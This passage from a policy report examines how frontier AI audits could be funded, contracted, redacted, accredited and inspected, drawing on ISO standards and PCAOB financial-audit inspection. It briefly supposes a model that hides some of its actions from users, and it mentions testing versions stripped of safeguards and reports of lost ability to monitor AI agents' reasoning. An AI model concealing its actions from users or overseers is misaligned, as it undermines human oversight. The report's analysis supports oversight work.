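Anthropic chose Accenture's Faculty in September, before it signed the accord, and cited the work's urgency as its reason for paying Faculty directly. It is also in talks with METR and other non-profits, which plan to use their own money to pilot "elements" of embedded evaluation.

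The two companies made different payment arrangements, but each selected its own assessors. An unpaid assessor has less to lose from a harsh report, but the public still can't tell whom the company considered and rejected.

### Ways to pay and choose

Brundage and colleagues discuss several alternatives to payment by the auditee but recommend none of them, because there is little evidence on how well each works. They think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention.

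Direct payment, the current system, is the fastest. A developer can sign a contract this month, pay enough to attract scarce specialists, and match the team to its own technology. Modest reforms, such as paying the auditor upfront, would make it less bad. New York's attorney general reached an agreement in 2008 under which rating agencies would be paid this way. An auditor that has already been paid cannot lose its fee by reporting bad news, although it can still lose the next contract.

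A pooled industry fund would put an intermediary between the company and the auditor. Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading developer contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. In July 2025, they put the top companies' capital spending at $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. They compare that with what large American companies pay for a financial audit. Because contributions are a percentage of spending, the fund would grow with the industry.

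The fund, run by an independent non-profit, would set qualification criteria for auditors, select them, and pay them. Auditors would also have a protected channel for reporting interference. Selecting and paying auditors through the fund would stop any one developer from directly rewarding a lenient auditor. But the developers share an interest in lenient audits, and if contributions are voluntary, they can threaten to stop paying. The fund's independence would depend on who appoints its managers and whether a company can leave after a bad report.

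A levy set by law would solve the second problem, because companies would have to pay regardless of what auditors found. If a regulator also assigned the auditors, the system would resemble the one in Gujarat. California's expert report has suggested considering assignment. Brundage and colleagues think even a small levy could pay for a large expansion of the field. However, the regulator would need enough expertise to match auditors to audits. The system would also need legislation, which could take years, and developers might lobby to weaken it.

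Philanthropy already funds much of the field and lets evaluators refuse company money. But Koivula and Tlaie call this funding unpredictable and insufficient for a larger system. Donors can also have their own interests, and a donation doesn't give the evaluator the right to enter a developer's office.

Insurers have a financial reason to want accurate audits, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Insurance and inspection have been combined before. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first of the TÜV organisations, which now inspect cars and many other products.

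An AI catastrophe, unlike a boiler explosion, could cause losses in many countries at once, which makes it hard to insure. Koivula and Tlaie therefore think insurers would need the support of strong liability laws. A policy limit also weakens an insurer's incentive to pay for a thorough investigation of the worst possible failures. An insurer that would pay at most $500 million towards a $50 billion disaster would bear only 1% of the loss. It would still have good reason to demand an audit for ordinary failures.

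Public evaluators don't need the developer's money. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while its American counterpart has far fewer resources. Public bodies can also handle classified information about weapons. But they answer to politicians, and a government that wants its AI companies to grow may not welcome unfavorable findings about them. They may also depend on voluntary cooperation, as many private evaluators do.

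The table summarises how the options compare. The ratings are judgements, since nobody has tested these arrangements against one another in AI.

| Option | Independence | Expertise | Speed | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company chooses and pays | Weak; the client can reward leniency | Can be strong, if the company wants a demanding audit | Fastest | Already in use |
| Pooled industry fund | Better, if the fund's managers are independent and companies can't withdraw | Strong, if the fund can hire specialists to choose auditors | Months to set up | Needs rivals to cooperate |
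| Levy, with a regulator assigning auditors | Strongest against pressure from developers | Depends on the regulator's ability to match teams to audits | Slow to start | Needs legislation |
| Philanthropy | No fee to lose, but donors and access still matter | Strong but small | Fast for existing groups | In use; hard to expand reliably |
| Insurers | Good for losses they would have to pay | Little experience of frontier AI | Slow until policies and liability are clear | Uncertain for catastrophic risks |
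| Public evaluators | Free of company fees, but open to political pressure | Strong in the UK; varies elsewhere | Fast where an institute exists | Needs steady public funding and a right of access |

A rule-maker can combine these options. A levy could pay private auditors, a regulator could assign them from a qualified list, and a public institute could re-check a sample of their work. This would keep the main parts of the Gujarat system while drawing on expertise that governments lack.

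Even without new legislation, a developer could give up some control over its audits. It could pay an outside body a fixed sum in advance for several audits, let that body choose the auditors, and guarantee every auditor access before the first audit begins. The developer could still object to a particular auditor because of security concerns or a conflict of interest, but it would have to publish how often it did so.

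## Who controls access, conclusions and publication

An auditor with no financial ties to a developer can still sign away the right to report its findings. Outsiders rarely see these agreements, but OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from some of the company's contracts. Under one, a tester may publish its work only after submitting it to OpenAI for "review and approval in writing". OpenAI's confidential information includes its unreleased models and their outputs and, under another excerpt, the tester's own work product and the terms of the agreement.

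Suppose a tester bound by all these terms finds, a week before release, that a model hides some of its actions from users. The tester can tell OpenAI but needs OpenAI's approval to tell anyone else. If approval is slow, the tester may not be free to explain why no report has appeared.

OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy. METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular have all published reports after this review, so the clause has not generally kept outside findings secret. But it gives OpenAI a veto, and a reader can't tell whether a company used its veto to correct a date or to soften a conclusion.

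Another excerpt ends confidentiality for most information after two years, but not for trade secrets, and allows legally required disclosures. A contract like this one would therefore not stop auditors from reporting serious findings to a regulator if rule-makers passed a law obliging them to.

### The contract, clause by clause

The wordings below are invented, though some of the weak ones resemble terms in use.

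| Clause | Weak wording | Strong wording |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The parties will agree the areas for assessment. | The auditor will assess the claims listed here. If the company withdraws a claim, the report will name it. |
| Method | The auditor will use methods that the company has approved. | The auditor chooses its methods. The company may object only on security or legal grounds, in writing. |
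| Access to systems | The company will provide such access as it considers appropriate. | The auditor will have the same access as the company's own risk assessors. The report will list every refusal. |
| Access to staff | The company will arrange suitable interviews. | The auditor may speak privately to any relevant employee. |
| Non-disclosure | All information, including this agreement, is confidential. | Only the listed categories are confidential. They exclude this agreement, the auditor's conclusions and reports to a regulator. |
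| Review of drafts | The auditor will make the changes that the company requires. | The company has ten business days to propose factual corrections. The auditor decides which to accept. |
| Redaction | The company may remove sensitive material. | The company may redact only on the listed grounds and must state the ground each time. |
| Publication | The auditor may publish with the company's consent. | The auditor will publish by a fixed date, whatever it concludes. |
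| Termination | Either party may end this agreement at any time. | The company may end the audit only for a serious breach. The auditor keeps its evidence and may publish its findings so far. |
| Retaliation | (No clause) | The company will not sue, withhold payment or cut agreed access because of a finding, or punish staff for authorised contact. |

A weak scope clause lets a company exclude a claim from the audit because it expects the claim to fail. Companies sometimes have good reasons to narrow an audit, such as a lack of time, so a strong clause lets them do it but makes the omission public. A company that controls the audit's method can avoid a failure less visibly, for example by insisting on prompts too weak to bring out a dangerous ability.

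If a company only has to give "appropriate" access, the auditor has to argue for each request. A rule that auditors get the same access as the company's own risk assessors is easier to enforce, because the company has already decided what its staff need for similar work. A fixed list would be too rigid because, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out, it may be difficult to anticipate every form of access an evaluator will need.

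A termination clause can also give a developer a veto over the report, for example if the developer can end a twelve-week audit in week ten and the auditor loses its evidence along with its access. But the developer has to be able to cut off access at once for security reasons, such as when a laptop is stolen. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* lists terms for revoking access as a possible precaution. A contract could let the developer suspend access immediately but require it to give its reasons in writing and allow the auditor to publish them.

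The hardest kind of retaliation to prohibit is not inviting the auditor back, though a contract for several audits at least postpones that risk.

A small evaluator negotiating alone is badly placed to win control over access, conclusions or publication. NPR describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and the companies they assess, which is a reason for evaluators to agree on minimum terms among themselves.

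### AEF-1

The AI Evaluator Forum tried to set such terms in *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) cites a version dated 4 December 2025. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, Charles Foster of METR and Samira Nedungadi of SecureBio helped write AEF-1, so evaluators largely wrote the standard for themselves.

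SecureBio describes how it meets the standard's requirements under five headings:

- **Sufficient access and resources.** SecureBio tests a version as close as possible to the one the developer will release, with the same tools and safeguards. It also asks for a version without safety filters or safety training, to find out what the model could do if someone got past the safeguards. It discloses which versions it received and says publicly if they weren't enough.
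- **Conflicts of interest.** It accepts money to cover its costs on some projects and refuses it on others, and discloses which. Funding never depends on the results, and no developer may control its research.
- **Analytic autonomy.** It chooses the methods, interprets the evidence and writes the report. Developers see the text in advance so that they can identify confidential business information.
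- **Transparent methods and results.** It publishes the tests it ran, the settings, the results and the dates of its access, with enough detail for a reader to interpret them.
- **Sensitive information.** It withholds hazardous biological details and protected intellectual property. Developers cannot redact results to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding, and SecureBio states whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions.

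These are SecureBio's own practices, and another evaluator could meet the same requirement differently. The third and fifth improve most on a contract that requires written approval, because they let the developer protect a secret without controlling the conclusion.

The Forum names Transluce, METR and SecureBio as early adopters. All three are evaluators, which limits what adoption can achieve, because an evaluator can promise on its own to disclose poor access but needs the developer's agreement to get good access.

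Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 cannot deal with developers using future access to influence current evaluations. AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a developer's competitor, but he notes that it does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling an evaluator.

Outsiders also struggle to check compliance. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) used AEF-1 to study evaluation projects from public documents, but could judge access and independence only from visible signs because the contracts were undisclosed. Publishing the contract, with prices and security details removed if necessary, would be an easy improvement.

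### The September letter and the developers' position

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for embedded evaluators, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. The letter's signatories include the AI pioneer and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of several evaluation organisations, who would benefit from better terms.

The letter contains five minimum conditions. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) is the best available statement of the developers' side. It comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The table compares the two documents.

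| Condition | Evaluators' letter, 2026 | Developers' report, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Full editorial control; no ownership by developers, other significant business with them or pay that depends on findings | "Independence of judgment"; sufficiently independent internal staff can also do some open-ended testing |
| Range of views | Several organisations with different expertise, free to say where they disagree | Several outside methods can strengthen confidence in a result |
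| Transparency | Public findings, methods and terms, with limited redaction; direct contact with the company's board | Clear methods and full reporting of results; no terms on who controls publication |
| Retaliation | Protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that survives an unflattering report | Silent |
| Access | "equivalent to that of their own highly privileged employees", except for third parties' sensitive data | "only the minimum information necessary" |

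Some of the gap comes from the documents' different purposes. The Frontier Model Forum described how its members test models, without prescribing standards, and excluded wider audits. It also wrote a year before the Hugging Face attack.

A "minimum necessary" rule for access limits leaks, but someone has to decide what is necessary before the auditor has seen the material, and under a voluntary arrangement that is the developer. Auditors often learn what to ask for from the first batch of documents. One compromise is to let them read widely inside the company but restrict what they can take away, since most of the security risk comes from copies leaving the building and auditors get most of the value from reading.

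The companies have since moved closer to the letter's position on access. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), frontier developers committed in September to give outside evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. Access is separate from editorial independence, because an evaluator could see everything and still need permission to publish.

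OpenAI's terms now allow more editorial independence than those in the 2025 excerpts, which required the company's written approval. Transluce keeps editorial control of its pilot report, but it still can't publish results on internal-only models.

Anthropic's September pledge does not by itself settle who controls the evaluators' reports. The best evidence of Anthropic's approach is that METR published the criticism, described earlier, of the company's risk report. Either Anthropic had no veto over that text or it chose not to use one. The next auditor needs to know which, because a company that has a veto could use it next time.

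### Redaction with a deadline and stated grounds

Companies have serious reasons to want some control over what auditors publish. A description of how a safeguard failed could help someone else get past it. Details of a training method could save a rival months of work. Transcripts may contain private conversations with customers who never agreed to an audit. In biology, even the auditor's test questions can be dangerous.

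Test questions also lose their value if a developer trains a later model on them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) summarises a Canadian counterpart's case for "selective disclosure", in which evaluators explain their purpose and methods but withhold hazardous datasets and ways of breaking safeguards. SecureBio decides which details are too hazardous with a set of questions that models should refuse, or by consulting academics, civil society and governments.

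These reasons justify withholding particular facts but rarely the conclusion. An auditor could leave out the prompts that bypassed a safeguard and still report that it failed in 12 of 40 attempts, or leave out the model's design and still report that the company ignored a warning.

The letter's signatories therefore propose a time-limited redaction process that would allow redactions only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security and public safety.

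The signatories don't specify how long the process should take or who should settle disputes, so a contract has to. It could work like this:

1. The auditor sends the company a complete draft.
2. Within ten business days, the company marks the passages it wants removed and gives a ground for each.
3. The auditor accepts the redaction, rewords the passage or refuses.
4. A person whom both sides named before the audit decides any remaining disputes within five days.
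5. The auditor publishes on the agreed date and states how many redactions there are, on what grounds, and whether they affect its conclusions.
6. The company's board, and the regulator if there is one, receive the full text.

The deadline for the company's review matters because delaying a finding can do as much harm as deleting it. If a company has a month to review a report and releases the model after a week, the warning comes too late for anyone who relied on the model in the meantime. The auditor should be able to publish a short statement of an urgent finding first and the details later.

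Intellectual property is the reason for redaction most open to abuse, since a company could claim that nearly any fact about its training is a secret. SecureBio's rule that developers can't redact unfavourable results helps, but it would help more if whoever settles disputes could see the disputed passage and had no stake in the company.

### OpenAI's dismissals and contact with outside evaluators

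Auditors also learn from employees, who have more to lose. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face hack. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired because of how he communicated with METR. He said that the company gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations.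 He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied doing.

OpenAI rejects their account. Its research leaders said in a statement on 9 October that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. They also said the investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" that the three had published. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* prints the statement in full. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reported that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI says the misconduct went further than that, but it has declined to argue the case in public.

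Without the underlying messages, outsiders can't tell who is right. A company needs to be able to dismiss someone who leaks its secrets, but an employee whose job includes talking to auditors needs to know beforehand what he may tell them. An audit contract could name the staff authorised to speak, list the few subjects that are off limits and promise that nobody will be punished for answering other questions. If the company disciplined one of those people during or soon after the audit, it would have to give written reasons to a board committee that the auditor could also address.

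Korbak and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI said on 9 October that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and it named METR among them in November. Apollo must bring OpenAI in when an unlisted employee contacts it. This makes it clearer which contacts are allowed, but it also means that employees with an unwelcome concern have to reveal themselves to the company before they can discuss it properly.

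### Whether embedding weakens independence

An embedded evaluator works alongside the people whose work she is judging, so she may grow fond of them and adopt their assumptions, such as the belief that a known flaw is normal. Embedded evaluation of AI is too new for anyone to have measured these effects. In financial auditing, the evidence on the effects of long acquaintance with clients is mixed, and most of it concerns auditors who spend less time with their clients than an embedded evaluator does.

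Rotation, which *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also suggests, is one safeguard, and short stays like those in OpenAI's pilots may be another. An evaluation organisation could go further by splitting its team so that embedded members gather evidence and colleagues who have never met the developer's staff draft the conclusions. Those colleagues would miss some context, but they would notice when an explanation sounds convincing only inside the company.

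Working inside a company also exposes the evaluator to surveillance. Company-managed laptops, escorts and activity logs are sensible security precautions, but they could also show the company what the evaluator suspects. If she searches on Tuesday for messages about a delayed safety test, managers could have an explanation ready by Wednesday. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that without adequate privacy for evaluators, it is hard to fully trust their independence or results.

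A contract can restrict the logs to a security team that may open them only when it suspects a breach. It can also let evaluators keep their notes where the company can't read them, or leave the notes with a neutral third party if they are too sensitive to take off site. Evaluators can also protect their tests. SecureBio keeps a set of questions that it shares with nobody and compares a model's scores on those and on the rest, to check whether the other questions have leaked.

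Embedding evaluators in a company is still worth some loss of independence when the audit depends on internal systems. An evaluator who can only send prompts to a model from outside will stay free of the company's influence, but she won't find out what the company's AI agents did on its internal network. There is much less reason to embed evaluators for a test of a public chatbot.

### Safe harbours for good-faith testing

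Audit contracts protect only the people a developer has invited. A researcher who tests a public chatbot for dangerous answers may be breaking its terms of use, and the company could close her account or sue. A safe harbour is a promise not to do this to people who test in good faith. It usually combines legal protection from lawsuits with technical protection from account suspension. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) reports that many speakers at an October 2024 workshop thought outside evaluators of AI needed more of both kinds of protection, and that software security already had legal protections and reporting systems that general-purpose AI lacked. The rules should define good faith in advance, for example as avoiding harm to users and reporting dangerous flaws privately first. Otherwise a company could see a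 researcher's results and then decide she had acted in bad faith.

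## Accrediting, inspecting and removing auditors

A good contract lets an auditor publish what it finds, but readers also need some assurance that the auditor knew where to look. Most industries provide this through a chain of organisations, each checking the next.

### The chain of trust

Suppose a British software company wants to show its customers that it manages AI responsibly. The chain works like this:

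1. A standard sets the criteria. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, lists the policies, responsibilities and risk assessments an organisation needs to manage its AI.
2. An accreditation body checks that auditors are competent and impartial enough to apply the standard. In the UK, this is UKAS.
3. An accredited auditor examines the company. BSI, a British standards and certification organisation, was the first to win UKAS accreditation for this work, after a pilot programme, according to BMTA's *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (2026). LRQA, another certifier, has it too.
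4. The company gets a certificate if it passes, and its customers rely on the certificate.

A customer who has never heard of the auditor can rely on UKAS instead. But neither UKAS nor the auditor can make up for a gap in the standard, however honest and skilled they are.

Accreditation has standards of its own:

- ISO/IEC 17011 governs accreditation bodies such as UKAS.
- ISO/IEC 17021-1 governs bodies that audit and certify management systems.
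- ISO/IEC 17025 governs testing and calibration laboratories.
- ISO/IEC 17065 governs bodies that certify products, processes and services.

An audit of a frontier developer doesn't fit neatly under any one of these. Capability testing is closest to laboratory work, and a review of how the company approves releases is closest to a management system audit. A certificate that a model is safe would be a product certification, but that would require a list of what a safe model must do, and there is no agreed list.

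### What ISO/IEC 42006 requires

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1 for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO/IEC, 2025). India's accreditation board, NABCB, sets out the clauses in its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist it uses to assess certifiers.

ISO/IEC 42006 contains the kind of experience threshold that the Californian and EU rules avoid. Each auditor must have:

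- education or training equivalent to university level
- at least four years' full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI systems
- at least 24 hours of training in auditing
- supervised experience of auditing management systems within the last five years, amounting to at least ten audit days or three audits
- up-to-date knowledge of AI and auditing.

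Someone who ran a company's computer network for four years and its chatbot for one could meet the work requirement, but a virologist could not, and a machine-learning researcher who has just finished a doctorate might not. Either could still take part as a technical expert, accompanied by an auditor. If California's agency copied this clause into its criteria under SB 813, it would add a minimum number of years of work experience that the legislature did not set.

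Other parts of the competence rules suit AI better. Every auditor must understand AI, management systems and the principles of auditing, but the technical knowledge needed for a particular client can be spread across the team. The team must also be able to trace signs of a serious incident back to the part of the management system that failed.

A team leader must have taken part in at least three management system audits, under an auditor who has already done three audits against ISO/IEC 42001. Nobody could have met that condition when the first ISO/IEC 42001 audits began, so for up to two years after the year of publication, the standard lets leaders count information-security audits instead.

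To protect its independence, a certifier can't advise its certification clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, or carry out their internal audits. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, individuals who have advised a client on its management system should normally wait two years before auditing that client. ISO/IEC 42006 also bans certifiers from outsourcing audits, although they may contract individual auditors and experts. That ban would rule out the subcontracting between organisations that Brundage and colleagues suggest.

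The clause on access is stronger than many of the terms frontier evaluators work under. Before the audit, the client must say which relevant records it can't share. If the certifier can't do an adequate audit without them, it must tell the client that the audit can't go ahead until access is arranged.

### Why a certified management system does not show that a model is safe

An auditor working to ISO/IEC 42001 checks whether a company identifies its risks, chooses controls and follows its own procedures. Certification does not require the auditor to find out what the company's models can do. A developer could follow a clear release procedure exactly and still release a dangerous model because it had set the danger threshold too high.

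The company also proposes which activities the certificate will cover. The certifier must check that this scope includes the significant risks. After that, it visits only about once a year, and a developer may release several models between visits. Each certificate must state that it does not authorise labelling of products, processes or services.

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The certificate is useful evidence that someone outside the company has checked its basic administration. METR later criticized one of Anthropic's risk reports, but this doesn't contradict the certificate, because the criticism concerned a particular conclusion about risk. The certificate could save a frontier auditor some time on governance, but the auditor would still have to do all the testing.

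### Four ways to approve auditors

Regulators can approve auditors through a public register, professional certification, accreditation of organisations or a government licence. The table describes the usual form of each.

| Design | Entry test | Continuing checks | Sanctions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public register | A form and supporting documents | Usually only after complaints | Removal from the list, which matters most if the law bans unregistered work | Low |
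| Professional certification | An exam, often with required experience | Renewal and further training | Loss of the title, though the person can often keep working | Moderate, and mostly paid by individuals |
| Accreditation of organisations | Assessors review procedures and staff, and watch audits | Regular reassessment | Narrower scope, suspension or withdrawal | High for a small firm |
| Government licensing | Whatever the law requires, possibly including practical tests | Inspections, if the state pays for inspectors | Fines and a ban on the work | High for the state and for applicants |

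A real scheme can mix them, as California's AB 1405 does with registration and licensing.

In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology judged professional certification the most promising way to raise quality. It planned for a consortium to first write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, on which a certification or registration scheme could later build. This order is sensible because an exam is hard to write before people agree on the skills it should test, but for some time buyers will have no British certificate to ask for. The government also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

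The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors is a professional body that launched in 2023 with plans for a code of conduct, training and eventually a certification programme. Professional bodies can move faster than governments, and their members know the work. But existing members benefit if it is hard for others to join, and an expelled member can keep auditing unless a law or a client requires membership.

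Bodies that certify people also have a standard, ISO/IEC 17024, and UKAS's *Technical Bulletins* cover the move to its 2026 edition. The standard governs how a certifier runs its exams, but following it doesn't ensure that an exam is relevant to frontier models. For instance, PECB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor* certificate requires 300 hours of auditing AI management systems rather than testing models.

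Brundage and colleagues propose a Frontier AI Auditor Accreditation Program that combines elements of accreditation and professional certification. It would have tiered certifications and specialty endorsements. An organisation might, for example, be endorsed to test for biological risks but not to review information security. Endorsements suit the field because they let a small specialist qualify for the work it does. Tiers are riskier because customers may see only the word "accredited" and miss that the auditor holds the lowest tier.

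For frontier audits, a regulator would do better to accredit the organisation, test the people who fill each role, and add a licence only once it can afford to inspect them. Approving only individuals would be a mistake, because a personal certificate doesn't show whether the holder's employer depends on one client or stores a developer's secrets safely. If the regulator approved only organisations, a firm could win accreditation with its best staff and send others to the audit.

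### How the United States inspects financial auditors

An entry test shows only what an auditor could do on the day of the test, so someone has to review finished audits to learn what the auditor does for a paying client.

The best-known inspector in financial auditing is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation supervised by the SEC. Congress created it in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Until then, accounting firms had mostly reviewed one another. Audit firms must register with the PCAOB, which annually inspects those with more than 100 public-company clients and inspects smaller ones about every three years (Thomson Reuters, *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*).

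Inspectors pick a sample of audits, mostly ones they consider risky, then read the firm's working papers and question the audit team. They put their concerns in writing, and the firm can respond before the report appears. In its report on Deloitte, the PCAOB (2026) sorts the results into several parts:

- Part I.A covers audits in which the firm lacked enough evidence to support its opinion.
- Part I.B covers other breaches of the rules.
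- Part I.C covers independence.
- Part II covers weaknesses in the firm's quality control.

The PCAOB keeps its criticisms of an audit firm's quality control private for 12 months and publishes them only if the firm fails to fix the problems. On 1 September 2026, the PCAOB (2026) expanded two earlier reports because problems remained unfixed. The delay gives firms a strong incentive to fix problems, but it leaves investors unaware of them for a year.

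The Part I.A deficiency rate is the share of inspected audits listed in that part. For the four largest firms combined, it rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Flook, 2026) gives 2025 rates of 5% for Deloitte and Ernst & Young, 9% for PwC and 13% for KPMG. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had much higher rates of 34% and 33%. Across all inspected firms, the PCAOB reported a rate of 39% in 2024, down from 46% in 2023. Inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

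A deficient audit can still end with correct accounts, so these rates don't mean that a third of BDO's clients published false accounts. *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, from the Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit industry, makes this point and adds that inspected audits may not be representative. Small samples also make rankings unreliable. Inspectors faulted six of the 64 PwC audits they reviewed. Even if they had chosen those 64 at random, PwC's true rate could have been anywhere from about 4% to 19%.

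The sudden fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026) puts the odds that it was due to chance alone at 1 in 14,000. The firms may have improved their audits, or the inspectors may have changed their methods or become more lenient. According to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*, the results came from a "mostly reconstituted board and inspection program".

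There is some evidence for each explanation. BDO and Grant Thornton still had high rates, so inspectors were still finding faults. But Canada's regulator, CPAB, recorded no similar drop that year. It found significant problems in 23% of the audit files it inspected in 2025, compared with 24% in 2024 and 34% in 2023 (CPAB, 2026). CPAB inspects different firms by different methods, so this is only weak evidence that something specific to the United States contributed to the drop there.

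#### Whether inspection improves audits

*Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared two groups of auditors of US-listed companies: those the PCAOB could inspect and those it could not, because foreign governments refused it access. The auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' internal controls, and their clients' accounts had fewer signs of manipulation. The two groups did not visibly differ before inspections began, which makes it more likely that inspection caused the improvement.

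Investors seem to have trusted companies' earnings figures more after inspections of auditors began. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, found that share prices responded more strongly to earnings news after that point. The published inspection reports may have mattered less than the inspections. Lennox and Pittman (2010), in *Auditing the Auditors*, found that companies choosing an auditor did not seem to treat the early reports as useful information about quality.

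This evidence is better than the evidence for experience or education thresholds, but it all comes from financial auditing, where inspectors have detailed rules to apply.

#### The PCAOB's position in late 2026

The PCAOB has survived a serious attempt to abolish it, as Canadian Accountant reports, but its chair, Erica Williams, left in July 2025, apparently at the request of the SEC's chairman. The SEC (2026) then approved a budget of $362.1 million for 2026, a cut of 9.4%. Most of the money comes from a fee on public companies, so the audit firms can't withhold it, but the SEC has to approve the amount each year.

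Enforcement has also weakened. The SEC and the PCAOB brought 39 actions against auditors in 2025, down from 58 the year before, according to the Brattle Group's *Brattle Report Finds Auditor Enforcement Fell Sharply in 2025 Amid Leadership Turnover* (2026). The PCAOB brought 84% of its 2025 actions before its chair, Erica Williams, resigned.

The PCAOB's new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, is reconsidering how it inspects firms. Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026) describes a possible shift towards firms' quality-control systems and greater use of automation and AI. Cohn's *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections* (2026) reports that Logothetis had outlined a wider overhaul by June. In October, PCAOB staff said that audit quality had continued to improve across a broad range of firms in 2025, according to Bramwell's *Audit Deficiency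 Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (2026).

### An inspectorate for AI audits

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a similar "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI. It would be a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. They hope this would combine public authority with the speed of a private organisation. In the meantime, they want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public analysis of how good existing audits are.

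The PCAOB's recent history suggests two changes to this design. The first is to fund the inspectorate through a levy fixed for several years, because an inspectorate that needs yearly approval for its budget is easy to weaken without changing any law. The second is to check whether a fall in deficiency rates means that auditors have improved or that inspectors have become lenient. Each year the inspectorate could give its inspectors an invented audit file with known flaws and publish how many they found. If auditors' deficiency rates halved while inspectors still found most of the planted flaws, the improvement would be more believable.

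Most inspection consists of reading the auditor's file. An inspector can see from the file whether an evaluator kept the final test questions separate or ignored a document that contradicted its conclusion. But a file can look complete even though the tests were poor, and the inspector may need a second auditor to do part of the work again. This is called re-performance, and it could work as follows:

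1. The developer keeps the audited version of the model, with its settings and safeguards, for a fixed period.
2. The inspectorate chooses some of the tests at random, plus any that look doubtful, and does not tell the first auditor in advance.
3. A second auditor, with no stake in the result, runs those tests from the first auditor's written method.
4. It then tests the same claim by a method of its own, before reading the first auditor's conclusion.
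5. The two auditors try to explain any differences, and the inspectorate decides whether a difference reflects carelessness or reasonable disagreement.

The repeat run shows whether the first auditor reported its tests accurately. The new method is needed to check the quality of those tests, because an auditor could honestly report a weak test, and repeating it would only reproduce the weak result.

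Suppose an auditor ran 15 tests and was careless with three of them. If the inspectorate repeats three of the 15 at random, it has a 52% chance of picking at least one careless test. If the same thing happens across three audits, the chance rises to 89%. Repeating a few tests per audit can therefore catch an auditor who is regularly careless, although it will often miss a single lapse.

Re-performance would be harder for the parts of an audit that rely on interviews. A second interviewer can ask the same employee the same questions, but the employee will have had time to prepare. The inspectorate may instead have to rely on interview notes and on asking staff whether the auditor recorded their answers fairly. Sending a second team into the developer also creates another chance for secrets to leak, and developers will reasonably object if this happens after every audit.

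### The PIP breast-implant case

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had approval to use. Hundreds of thousands of women received its implants. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified PIP's quality system under EU law, which allowed PIP to sell the implants across Europe.

TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and gave notice each time. PIP hid the industrial silicone from the auditors. TÜV Rheinland never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants tested. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, and a French court convicted PIP's founder in 2013.

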